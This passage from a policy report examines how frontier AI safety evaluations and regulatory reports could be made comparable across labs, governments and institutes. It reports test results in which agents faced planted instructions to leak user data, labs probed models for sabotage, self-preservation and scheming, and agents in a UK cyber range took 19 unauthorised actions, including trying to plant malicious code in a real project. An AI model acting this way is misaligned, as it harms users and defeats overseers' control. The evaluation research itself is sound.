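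None of these methods corrects for a lab's lack of effort in eliciting a model's best performance. If the first lab barely tried with model A, the low score would count as low ability, and the error would affect every comparison.

### What four governments ask labs to report

Labs also have to translate their results for the governments that read their reports. From January 2027, a large lab that operates throughout the United States and Europe will have to report under at least four sets of rules.

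| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Risks | Systemic risks, including harmful manipulation | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same as California | Same as California |
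| Report on a new model | A Model Report to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on the market | A transparency report at or before release | A public transparency report at or before release | The same, with summaries that a machine can read |
| Incidents | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach | Labs must report critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger | Same as New York |

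The three American laws are very similar. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* list the same ten topics for a lab's safety framework, in almost the same words. Both let a lab put the required information in its system card, so one document can satisfy both. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a "de facto national compliance standard", but another firm's analysis, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), calls the Illinois law part of an "emerging patchwork".

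Both descriptions are partly true, because the laws share their main headings but add different duties. Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. The auditors must be able to see unredacted documents, and the lab must publish a redacted copy of their report. Large labs must also tell New York who owns them every two years, and Illinois every year. They send regulators in both states a summary of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

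Shared headings do little to make test results comparable. The New York and Illinois laws require every frontier developer to publish seven basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their frameworks. Neither law requires developers to state the harness, token budget, number of attempts or human baseline, so a lab could comply with both without giving readers what they need for even the simplest conversion.

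Illinois comes a little closer by requiring machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims", but it doesn't specify the fields. One lab could publish a score for every task and another a paragraph of text, and no program could compare the two. New York may be better placed to fix this, because its new regulatory office has the power to consider additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps ask for test settings without a new law.

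The European rules are harder to match with the others. A lab can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the Code of Practice or in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories send their Model Report to the AI Office, whereas the New York and Illinois reports are for the public. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also commits signatories to the view that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art". A lab therefore has to revise what it writes for the Code as methods improve, even if the same text would satisfy a requirement to describe its own approach for years.

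The two systems also define risks differently. Under the New York and Illinois laws, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a model helps a criminal group carry out an attack under close human direction, the harm seems to fall outside that part of the definition. European rules for the most advanced models cover cybersecurity risks more broadly, as well as manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A lab would have to expand an assessment written for New York before submitting it to the EU.

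A common format would also save less time if every regulator followed it with its own questions. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, found them less simple than the title suggests.

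Some American state laws provide for a mapping between state and federal rules. If federal rules on incident reporting and audits are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those of Illinois, the state's regulator must designate them, and a lab that complies with them then counts as complying with the state law. New York's version applies only to incident reports. This resembles the American decision to accept foreign companies' accounts prepared under international standards without a reconciliation, but the federal bills are still pending, so labs can't yet rely on them.

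### OpenAI's single framework for California and Europe

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains the same safety practices to two governments. It serves as the safety framework that California requires and as the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the EU Code.

OpenAI first had to combine California's definition of catastrophic risk with the EU's definition of systemic risk. It calls both "systemic" risks and sorts them into four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI uses the broader meaning, which is a sensible way to satisfy both governments. For example, the cyber category includes models that make attacks easier for people as well as models that attack on their own.

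It then sorted models' abilities into numbered tiers, much of which was a relabelling of the company's internal Preparedness Framework. The condition for Tier 3 in cyberattacks is almost word for word the framework's condition for "Critical", the level that GPT-6 Astra later reached. Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats repeats the framework's "High" threshold, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. A reader who knows one document can therefore find the same danger level in the other.

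Relabelling was not enough for every risk, because a common heading doesn't supply a missing evaluation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and gives no levels for it, partly because it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Most of its tiers for loss of control are also provisional.

Combining the definitions may also have obscured a difference between them. The American laws cover the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, while OpenAI's definition gives the example of more than 50 fatalities. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the legal definition but not match OpenAI's example. OpenAI's definition is still broad enough to include such an incident, since it covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", but a reader who relied on the number would wrongly exclude it.

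OpenAI equates the EU's Model Report with California's transparency report, so it can base both on the same assessment. It still needs separate procedures for some duties. Every six months, it decides whether to update the report on its most capable models covered by the EU rules. It also updates reports on covered models if something undermines its earlier conclusions. One subsidiary is responsible for US compliance, and an Irish subsidiary is responsible for EU compliance. Major changes to the framework go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish subsidiary's board.

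OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework alongside the new legal document. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. This internal framework can cover models below the legal computation thresholds and use its own definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore has to keep two frameworks consistent, and a change to an internal threshold may require a matching change in the legal document. Keeping them consistent may take more work than the first translation did.

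OpenAI's published framework doesn't name New York or Illinois. Those states' laws are so close to California's that adding them should take little rewriting, apart from the Illinois audit. Rewriting can't replace that audit, because an outside auditor will have to check whether OpenAI does what it promised in the framework.

Neither the framework nor the announcement gives a cost or the staff time. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warns on OpenAI's behalf that a patchwork of state laws would "divert developer resources" from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies, but he doesn't give a figure. His concern about small companies applies less to the present laws, because the frameworks, risk summaries and audits are compulsory only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A lower limit in future laws would make it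 more relevant. New York and Illinois will also charge large labs a proportionate share of the cost of running their schemes, but neither law sets an amount.

### Thirty mappings or eleven

The number of translations grows quickly when every lab has its own format and every reader wants a different one. Suppose six labs report to five readers: the European Union, California, New York, Illinois and a government testing institute. If each lab writes a separate translation for each reader, they need 6 × 5 = 30 translations. With a common format, each lab translates into it once and each reader translates out of it once, for a total of 6 + 5 = 11.

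The difference grows when the mappings have to be maintained. If every lab and every reader changes its format once a year, the direct arrangement requires 60 revisions, because the formats at both ends of each of the 30 mappings change. The common format requires 11, or 22 if it also changes once.

A common format saves less work when laws are similar. If one document satisfies all three American states, the labs have three readers instead of five. They then need 18 direct mappings, or nine through a common format, so the common format saves nine mappings instead of 19. States that copy one another's laws can therefore achieve much of what a common format would, at least for reports.

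Comparing six labs with one another would take 15 mappings if each pair of test suites were linked directly, but six if every suite were linked to one common scale. Avoiding a mapping saves more work for results than for reports, because mapping results may require anchor tasks or new test runs, while mapping reports may require only a few paragraphs. But a common scale for dangerous abilities is also much harder to build than a common list of headings, so labs are furthest from achieving the largest potential reductions in work.

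Readers would save work too, which matters to a body as small as the EU's evaluation unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit has 36 staff. Labs have less reason to reduce this work because they don't do it themselves.

A common format puts information through two translations instead of one, and the count leaves out what each may lose. If every translation preserves 90% of what the reader needs, a direct mapping preserves 90% and a common format 81%. An error in the format would also affect every lab and reader. If OpenAI's "fatalities" had replaced "death or serious injury" in a common format, all six labs' reports to all five readers could have contained the same mistake, although a single correction would have fixed them all.

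## What happened when labs and governments shared evaluations

Converting results from one test to another works only if each test gives the same result whoever runs it. Government institutes have checked this by having several teams run the same benchmark on the same model. In the first trial, the teams' scores on a simple maths test differed by more than six points.

### Three institutes test one model

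In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, in a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results. The teams used public benchmarks that models had nearly mastered because they wanted to study the testing process rather than the model.

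GSM8K consists of school maths word problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The Singaporean team still measured a score of 89.9%, while the American team measured 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to output parsing, in which software picks the final answer out of the model's text. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

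In a test for a dangerous ability, a fault like this could change whether a model's score crosses a threshold. If the threshold had been 93%, Singapore would have cleared the model while the other two institutes flagged it.

SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers aren't in the text, to see whether a model makes something up. For this test, the teams deliberately wrote their prompts in different ways.

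| | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| Prompts for SQuAD2.0 | Four examples, basic instructions | No examples, basic instructions | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The American team had spent extra time improving its prompts and scored more than nine points above the British team. Neither team had made a mistake. The lower score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the higher score is closer to what a determined user would get. The institutes found it more informative to report the range of scores across prompting strategies than to settle on one strategy.

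Testers can find errors by sharing code and logs, but differences in effort will remain even when everyone's code works. A report therefore has to state how hard the tester tried.

### Ten languages, then agents

The American team had also found that Llama did much better in English than in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. Singapore led a second exercise on languages in early 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes this exercise. Institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK also took part. They tested the safeguards of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with about 700 prompts on harms such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. A third language model judged the responses, and people who knew each language checked its verdicts.

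Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. Singapore ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and considered the results consistent enough to rely on a single run. These repeated runs show that one team could reproduce its own results, which is easier than reproducing another team's. Japan and Australia each ran one language independently with the same test settings, to see whether a slightly different computing environment affected the scores.

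The same nine members then tested agents, with results released in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports several changes. The institutes used two judge models instead of one, and kept the judges' verdicts off the human annotators' main sheets so that annotators wouldn't simply follow them. Annotators also recorded whether an agent had made things up or contradicted itself, which helped to distinguish unsafe behaviour from incompetence.

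Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, an agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to someone else. Model A, the larger of the two, handled 46% of tasks safely on average across languages, and Model B handled 23%.

Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. When they disagreed, the judges were usually too lenient. For instance, when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked a failure but some judges marked a pass. If a judge disagreed with people on 23% of tasks and always erred towards leniency, a model that people scored at 46% would score 69%. The real effect would be smaller, since some disagreements went the other way. Even so, two institutes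 could report quite different results from the same transcripts if one used human annotators and the other used a judge model.

Small differences in counting rules can change a reported result. Canada's chapter of the report gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and France's gives it as 60%. The two chapters may have treated tasks that annotators could not judge differently. 89 passes would be 57.1% of all 156 tasks, but 60% of 148 if eight were excluded.

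Pass rates can also be misleading when a model is bad at the task. In tests for leaks of sensitive information, Model B's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought this was because the model often failed to use the translated tools and so could not complete the harmful actions. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

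### Which settings changed the scores

The other half of the exercise covered cyberattacks. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025) ran these tests with two sets of hacking puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode has 79 that proved much easier. The institutes agreed to start with ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the same temperature and tools. They then changed one setting at a time for two open models, E and F.

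| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Benchmark, from InterCode to Cybench | The largest effect: Model E solved about 68% on one and 11% on the other |
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Token limit, from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Attempts per task, from five to ten | Little further reduction in uncertainty |
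| Additional reasoning instructions | No significant effect |
| One tool removed | Scores fell slightly; without the Python tool, token use on InterCode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F |

The temperature result shows that using the same settings doesn't always create the same test conditions. Model F had two other settings that already kept it from choosing unlikely words, which may be why raising the temperature made little difference. Readers could not have found this possible explanation in a report that listed only the temperature.

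The report's list of key findings also swaps the two models, listing Model F as the one that got worse at higher temperatures. UK AISI's online account, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the swap, so a tester who read only either summary would adjust the wrong model.

The best token limit soon changed as well. These models gained almost nothing beyond one million tokens, but by 2026 UK AISI was testing models that were still improving at 100 million. A standard that fixed the limit at 2.5 million would have badly underestimated them. The institutes instead recommended that testers find the point where extra tokens stop helping a comparable model and set the limit beyond it. That advice should stay useful for longer than any particular number.

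Flaws in the tests caused some failures. The instructions for one InterCode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a download that the simulated computer couldn't make, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's, although a more capable model could often have worked around them.

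Institutes that share a faulty test will all underestimate the model and still agree with one another, so agreement between testers shows only that they ran the test the same way.

### Who ran the models

The agent exercise was meant to show which settings matter, so it is weaker evidence on whether different institutes get the same score. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It examined every member's role in the Network's three published exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Many of the other institutes translated prompts or annotated responses that a lead institute had produced.

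Kenya, for example, wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, although they caution that the published reports may omit some of what participants did. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, isn't listed as a participant in either.

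Nine governments put their names to the 2025 results, but the results came from far fewer than nine independent measurements. Dividing the work this way saves money and brings in people who know the languages, but it also left some of the people best placed to notice scoring errors with little control over the scoring. The judge models' judgments differed from human judgments most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, was not a member. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work, and be free to publish its own findings.

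### British and American tests before release

The US and UK institutes have also tested unreleased models together. In late 2024 they examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published joint reports on both. The two institutes got opposite results on o1's hacking ability.

| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 40, all public | 47, of which 32 were private |
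| o1's result | 45% of all tasks | 36% of tasks at "apprentice" level |
| Best earlier model | 35% | 46% |

Seen alone, the American figures would make o1 look like a clear advance, and the British figures would make it look like a step back. The institutes used different tasks, so their results could both be correct. The joint report was valuable because it presented the results together, which let readers see that the evidence on o1 was mixed. But it didn't show whether the two institutes would have got the same result from the same test. To find out, each would have had to run some of the other's challenges.

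### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In early summer 2025, two rival labs similarly tested each other's models. OpenAI ran its safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. The labs looked for tendencies towards bad behaviour and did not try to estimate the risk of any particular catastrophe. Both published their findings that August.

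Anthropic simulated situations in which a model could help with misuse, flatter a user who was wrong, sabotage its work or try to preserve itself. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved best. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

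OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed their instructions, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or schemed against their users. It found that the models followed the order of priority among instructions well but were easier to jailbreak than o3. In the tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but also gave more wrong answers. Neither behavior is clearly safer, because a refusal doesn't help someone who needs an answer and a confident mistake may do harm.

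Each lab therefore highlighted weaknesses that the other had not emphasised in its own testing. This supports the argument for exchanging tests, since the two sets of tests did not share all their blind spots. The exchange did not measure how much those blind spots overlapped, because nobody had planted known flaws for the labs to find.

The labs warned readers not to treat the results as exact comparisons. Each lab had more knowledge of its own models and better access to them, so it might elicit more from them or design tests around their known behavior. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* says the labs used ordinary developer interfaces, with some safety filters relaxed so they wouldn't interfere with the tests. So when GPT-4o cooperated with misuse, it had less protection than the product most people used.

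With little extra work, OpenAI and Anthropic could have each run both sets of tests on all six models. Readers could then have separated the effect of the test from the effect of the lab running it. Any difference between the two labs' scores for the same model on the same test would have had to come from the harness, the settings, the grading or chance.

### Agreements, secrecy and shared software

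A government institute needs a lab's permission to test an unreleased model. The US institute, now called CAISI, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and had agreements with five labs by mid-2026. These agreements are voluntary. Institutes also make agreements with one another. The UK government announced a memorandum under which the British and Australian institutes will share what they learn about models' abilities, develop best practice for testing and possibly exchange staff.

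Outsiders usually can't read the contracts that govern this access, so Adan and colleagues had to judge evaluators' independence from public evidence. Readers of a report may therefore not know whether the lab could delay it or remove parts of it.

The institutes also limit what they publish. They named both models in the exercise on languages but did not reveal which one got which score, and they named neither model in the exercise on agents. This probably makes it easier to discuss failures without embarrassing a company, but it prevents anyone else from repeating the test on the same models. AISI says the questions Network members had yet to settle after their meeting in San Diego include what evaluators should share and what they should withhold.

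Shared software avoids some of these problems. Before the Seoul summit in May 2024, UK AISI open-sourced Inspect, its toolkit for building and running evaluations (*Our fourth progress report*). Inspect represents messages, tool calls and other parts of a test in a standard way, so a second team can run the same code on a different model. The Network's pilot used both Inspect and Moonshot, an open toolkit that Singapore's institute also uses. In the cyber tests on agents, the institutes ran Cybench with code CAISI had published, although the United States did not take part.

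If all three institutes in the pilot had used the same parser and token limit, their first GSM8K scores would probably have been much closer. But if that parser had been the faulty one, all three would have scored the model too low and nobody would have noticed. A common toolkit makes a test easier to repeat, but an occasional run on different software is still worthwhile. Testers who share a toolkit can also still choose their own prompts, and different prompts produced the gap of more than nine points on SQuAD2.0.

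### An American test that outsiders can't read

The United States has since begun to build a common test of its own. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House said in August that it had finished the framework on time, but it did not release the text.

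The benchmark is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order is meant to work. A model that passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

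If every lab takes part in a secret test, officials with clearance can rank all the models on the same tasks, which readers of the labs' own reports cannot do. Labs can't train their models on questions they have never seen, so the test should stay useful for longer than a public one. Secrecy also keeps attackers from learning which weaknesses the government is most worried about.

But almost nobody else can use the results. Another government can't tell whether its own tests are easier or harder. A lab that learns only whether its model crossed the threshold can't work out what that means for its internal scores. Participation is also voluntary, so a lab that expects an awkward result may decline to take part, leaving a gap in the ranking.

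Errors are a more serious worry. Singapore found its mistake on GSM8K because two other teams had run the same benchmark and were willing to compare code. An agency that writes, runs and marks a secret test alone may never discover a similar mistake. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar criticism and proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on money from AI companies. Agencies would still make the final decision. Independent assessment would take extra time and money, but a second team with clearance could catch at least the simpler mistakes.

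The government could also make the results more useful without publishing the questions. It could state which abilities the test covers, what harness and token limit it uses, and how many attempts each model gets. It could also publish the scores of a few reference models, so outsiders could roughly relate scores on the secret test to scores on their own tests.

### Why access is not enough

Access to labs has improved quickly since September 2026, when the heads of several labs promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of that access useful. Access alone was not enough in the Network's pilot, where three institutes had equal access to the same model and still disagreed. Their scores became good evidence only after they compared code, found the cause, and published both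 the error and the correction.

Some questions still require access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on what happens inside a company, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and what staff do when they see something worrying. No public benchmark measures these things. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it hopes to do this kind of work itself, but the July incident supports the argument.

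Evaluators can make their findings usable as evidence by publishing enough for others to check their reasoning. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months and clear procedures for raising urgent concerns. It suggests starting with how a lab monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the lab's models are aligned. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says evaluators should also disclose the nature of their access, which would let readers judge how much the evaluators could have missed.

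On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the arrangement as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. If labs offer different levels of access, clean reports from two labs can't be compared, because one evaluator may have been able to look in places the other could not. A common description of access would therefore be useful in any reporting format.

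### Tests that reached real systems

Outside testing can itself cause harm. In 2026 UK AISI compared an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks, with a new one by running seven models on them, for 122 runs in total. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of those runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI said none of the attempts caused real-world harm.

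The testers had given the agents unrestricted internet access and turned off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their full abilities. Both choices are good elicitation practice, but together they made an accident more likely. Shepparton News reports that OpenAI also disclosed a separate incident that followed a misconfiguration at its outside tester, Irregular.

If every tester responds by tightening its own controls, their results will become harder to compare. An agent without the internet can't look up a known flaw or download a tool, so it may score lower than the same agent with a filtered connection. Common operating rules could reduce the risk of accidents without making results harder to compare. They could specify what an agent may connect to, who watches it, when to stop a run, and how quickly to warn anyone it affects. OpenAI has promised to bring together national institutes,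 independent evaluators and other labs to work on shared practices for high-risk tests. Labs may find such rules easier to accept than a common test, because each could keep its own tasks and scoring.

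## Who could write a common standard, and how fast

Labs may accept common rules for risky tests more readily than a common test, but someone has to write either one. Experts need time to find the flaws in a draft, while frontier AI changes within months. A small group can write quickly, but the labs and governments outside it have little reason to adopt the result. People who doubt that now is the time for labs to converge often doubt that any standard can be good, timely and widely used at once.

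### How an ISO standard gets written

SC 42, the AI committee shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the obvious body to write a worldwide standard. The committee's members are countries, and each country's national standards body casts one vote. Companies take part through national committees. The private sector leads the American one, INCITS/AI.

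A standard normally goes through six stages. The times below follow the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' rules of procedure.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start; two-thirds of those voting must agree, and several must promise experts | Usually 12 weeks |
| Preparation | A working group writes the draft | No fixed time, often a year or more |
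| Committee | Members comment until they reach consensus | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote on the draft | 8 weeks for translation, 12 for the vote |
| Approval | A final yes-or-no vote, which members can skip if the draft needs no technical changes | 8 weeks |
| Publication | Editors prepare the text | A few weeks |

If each step happens once and the comment round is as short as possible, the votes, comments and translation take 48 weeks (12 + 8 + 20 + 8), not counting the time to write the draft. ISO lets committees choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months from project approval to publication, and estimates that a typical standard takes about three years from the first proposal. Members then review the standard at least every five years.

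NIST has tried to shorten the process by doing much of the writing in advance. In March 2025 it began a pilot of "zero drafts", texts that are as complete as possible before a standards committee sees them. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines one of the two drafts it planned. Anyone could comment by email until 12 September 2025, so outsiders could influence this text much earlier than they usually can in SC 42. The comments became public records. NIST would then write the full draft, take more comments and submit it to INCITS/AI. If INCITS/AI proposed it and SC 42 accepted it, the usual process would begin, and NIST would have no more say than any other contributor to a national body.

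This probably saves less time than it seems to. Six months passed between the start of the pilot and the deadline for comments on an outline, and the 48 weeks of formal steps would still have to follow. But members might agree sooner if they had precise wording to argue about from the start.

NIST also kept the draft general, because it thought the field was changing too fast for a detailed standard. The planned text would define terms and help organisations choose suitable methods, with examples and current techniques left to appendices. Some of the definitions would help readers of model reports. NIST uses "evaluation" for any documented judgement of whether something meets a set of criteria, and "testing" only for a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. By these definitions, ExploitBench is a test, but the expert-led attack on a browser that OpenAI used in rating GPT-6 Astra is an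 evaluation and probably not a test. NIST found that people use "red teaming" inconsistently, both within AI and between AI and other fields.

But a lab could adopt all of this vocabulary without stating its token limit or its human baseline. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when it compared existing standards with the labs' safety frameworks. It concluded that the standards are often abstract, were not designed for frontier AI and are not updated fast enough. It recommends combining the systematic approach of international standards with the frameworks' attention to frontier risks.

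### Europe's late standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act, and set a legal deadline of 30 April 2025. The standards cover risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things, for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices. Both bodies missed the deadline.

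In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up the work, such as publishing some delayed standards straight after a successful enquiry vote, without the final vote. They now aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, 43 months after the request instead of the planned 23. The first draft, on quality management, reached public enquiry on 30 October. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that the standards support. Many of those rules were due to apply from August 2026, and the proposal would delay them until as late as December 2027.

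These standards would have done little for frontier evaluations even if they had arrived on time, because they were not written for general-purpose models. The EU used a different process for those models, the Code of Practice. Independent experts chosen by the Commission began work on it in September 2024, took comments on successive drafts from hundreds of organisations and individuals, and published the final text on 10 July 2025. It was about ten weeks late, but the whole process took less than ten months. The experts could move faster because they didn't need national bodies to vote on each draft. They also let companies define their own risk tiers, which avoided one of the hardest arguments.

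New models come out much faster than either kind of document. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview within 134 days, about 67 days apart on average. At that rate, a lab would release eight models during an 18-month ISO project and 16 during a 36-month one. This is a serious problem for a standard that specifies particular tasks or a token limit, but much less of a problem for a rule that labs must state their token limit, because that rule would have been equally useful for all three Anthropic models.

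### The Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation

The labs already have a body that can write guidance quickly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum's 2024 brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* warned that the science of measuring AI safety was still relatively immature. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how companies test for abilities that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or let a model act dangerously on its own. It presents this as a snapshot of current practice across the field.

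Member companies fund the Forum and decide what it works on, and nobody has to follow its advice. A description of common practice is also limited as a standard, because a weakness that all the members share can look like normal practice. For instance, none of the three model reports from 2025 gave a full account of elicitation, so a standard that faithfully summarized what those labs published would not have required one.

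The Appia Foundation has a broader membership and a more ambitious plan. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, launched it on 17 June. Three of its 13 initial members (Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) develop large AI models. The others were the chip designer Arm, the payments company Mastercard, five industrial and electronics firms (Ericsson, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens), and three assurance and compliance firms (Armilla AI, Naaia and Nemko). Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, were not initial members.

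Appia plans to turn international standards, which are often general, into criteria that an assessor can check. Its specifications will have two layers, one with requirements and guidance and the other with what assessors need to test against them. They will be modular, so each company is assessed only on the parts that apply to its role, and companies further down the supply chain can reuse the evidence. For example, if an assessor confirms that a lab meets the modules for a language model, a hospital software company that builds on the model could rely on that finding and pay only for an assessment of what it added.

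Reuse would save a lot of repeated work, but evidence about a model doesn't always carry over to a product. A customer who adds a stronger harness could give the model abilities that the lab's assessor never saw. Appia's modules would need to list the changes that invalidate the earlier evidence.

The launch announcement gives no date for the first specifications and doesn't mention tests for weapons or cyberattacks. Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, talked about AI that makes decisions on loans, schools and jobs, but OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said Appia could help turn frontier practices into open specifications. The foundation may therefore produce a useful standard for ordinary AI products well before it writes one for dangerous abilities, if it writes one at all.

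Appia has a possible shortcut to ISO. SC 42's parent committee lets approved outside organisations submit a finished specification directly to the enquiry vote. The Joint Development Foundation, which hosts Appia, used this route for SPDX, a format for listing software components, which became an international standard in 2021. That was ten years after SPDX's first version, so companies had plenty of time to find its faults before any country voted on it.

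A reporting format for frontier models could follow the same order. A small group would publish a first version within months, labs would use it, and ISO would vote on a later version once it had worked in practice. The early versions would be timely but imperfect, and the formal vote would mainly help spread the format to other countries. The plan depends on labs using the first version voluntarily, and some may not.

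### AISI's path from best practice to formal standards

UK AISI proposes a similar order with a government institute in the lead. On 22 September 2026 the British prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the institute's contribution, which would be to identify the practices labs most urgently need, develop them with companies and other governments, and help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

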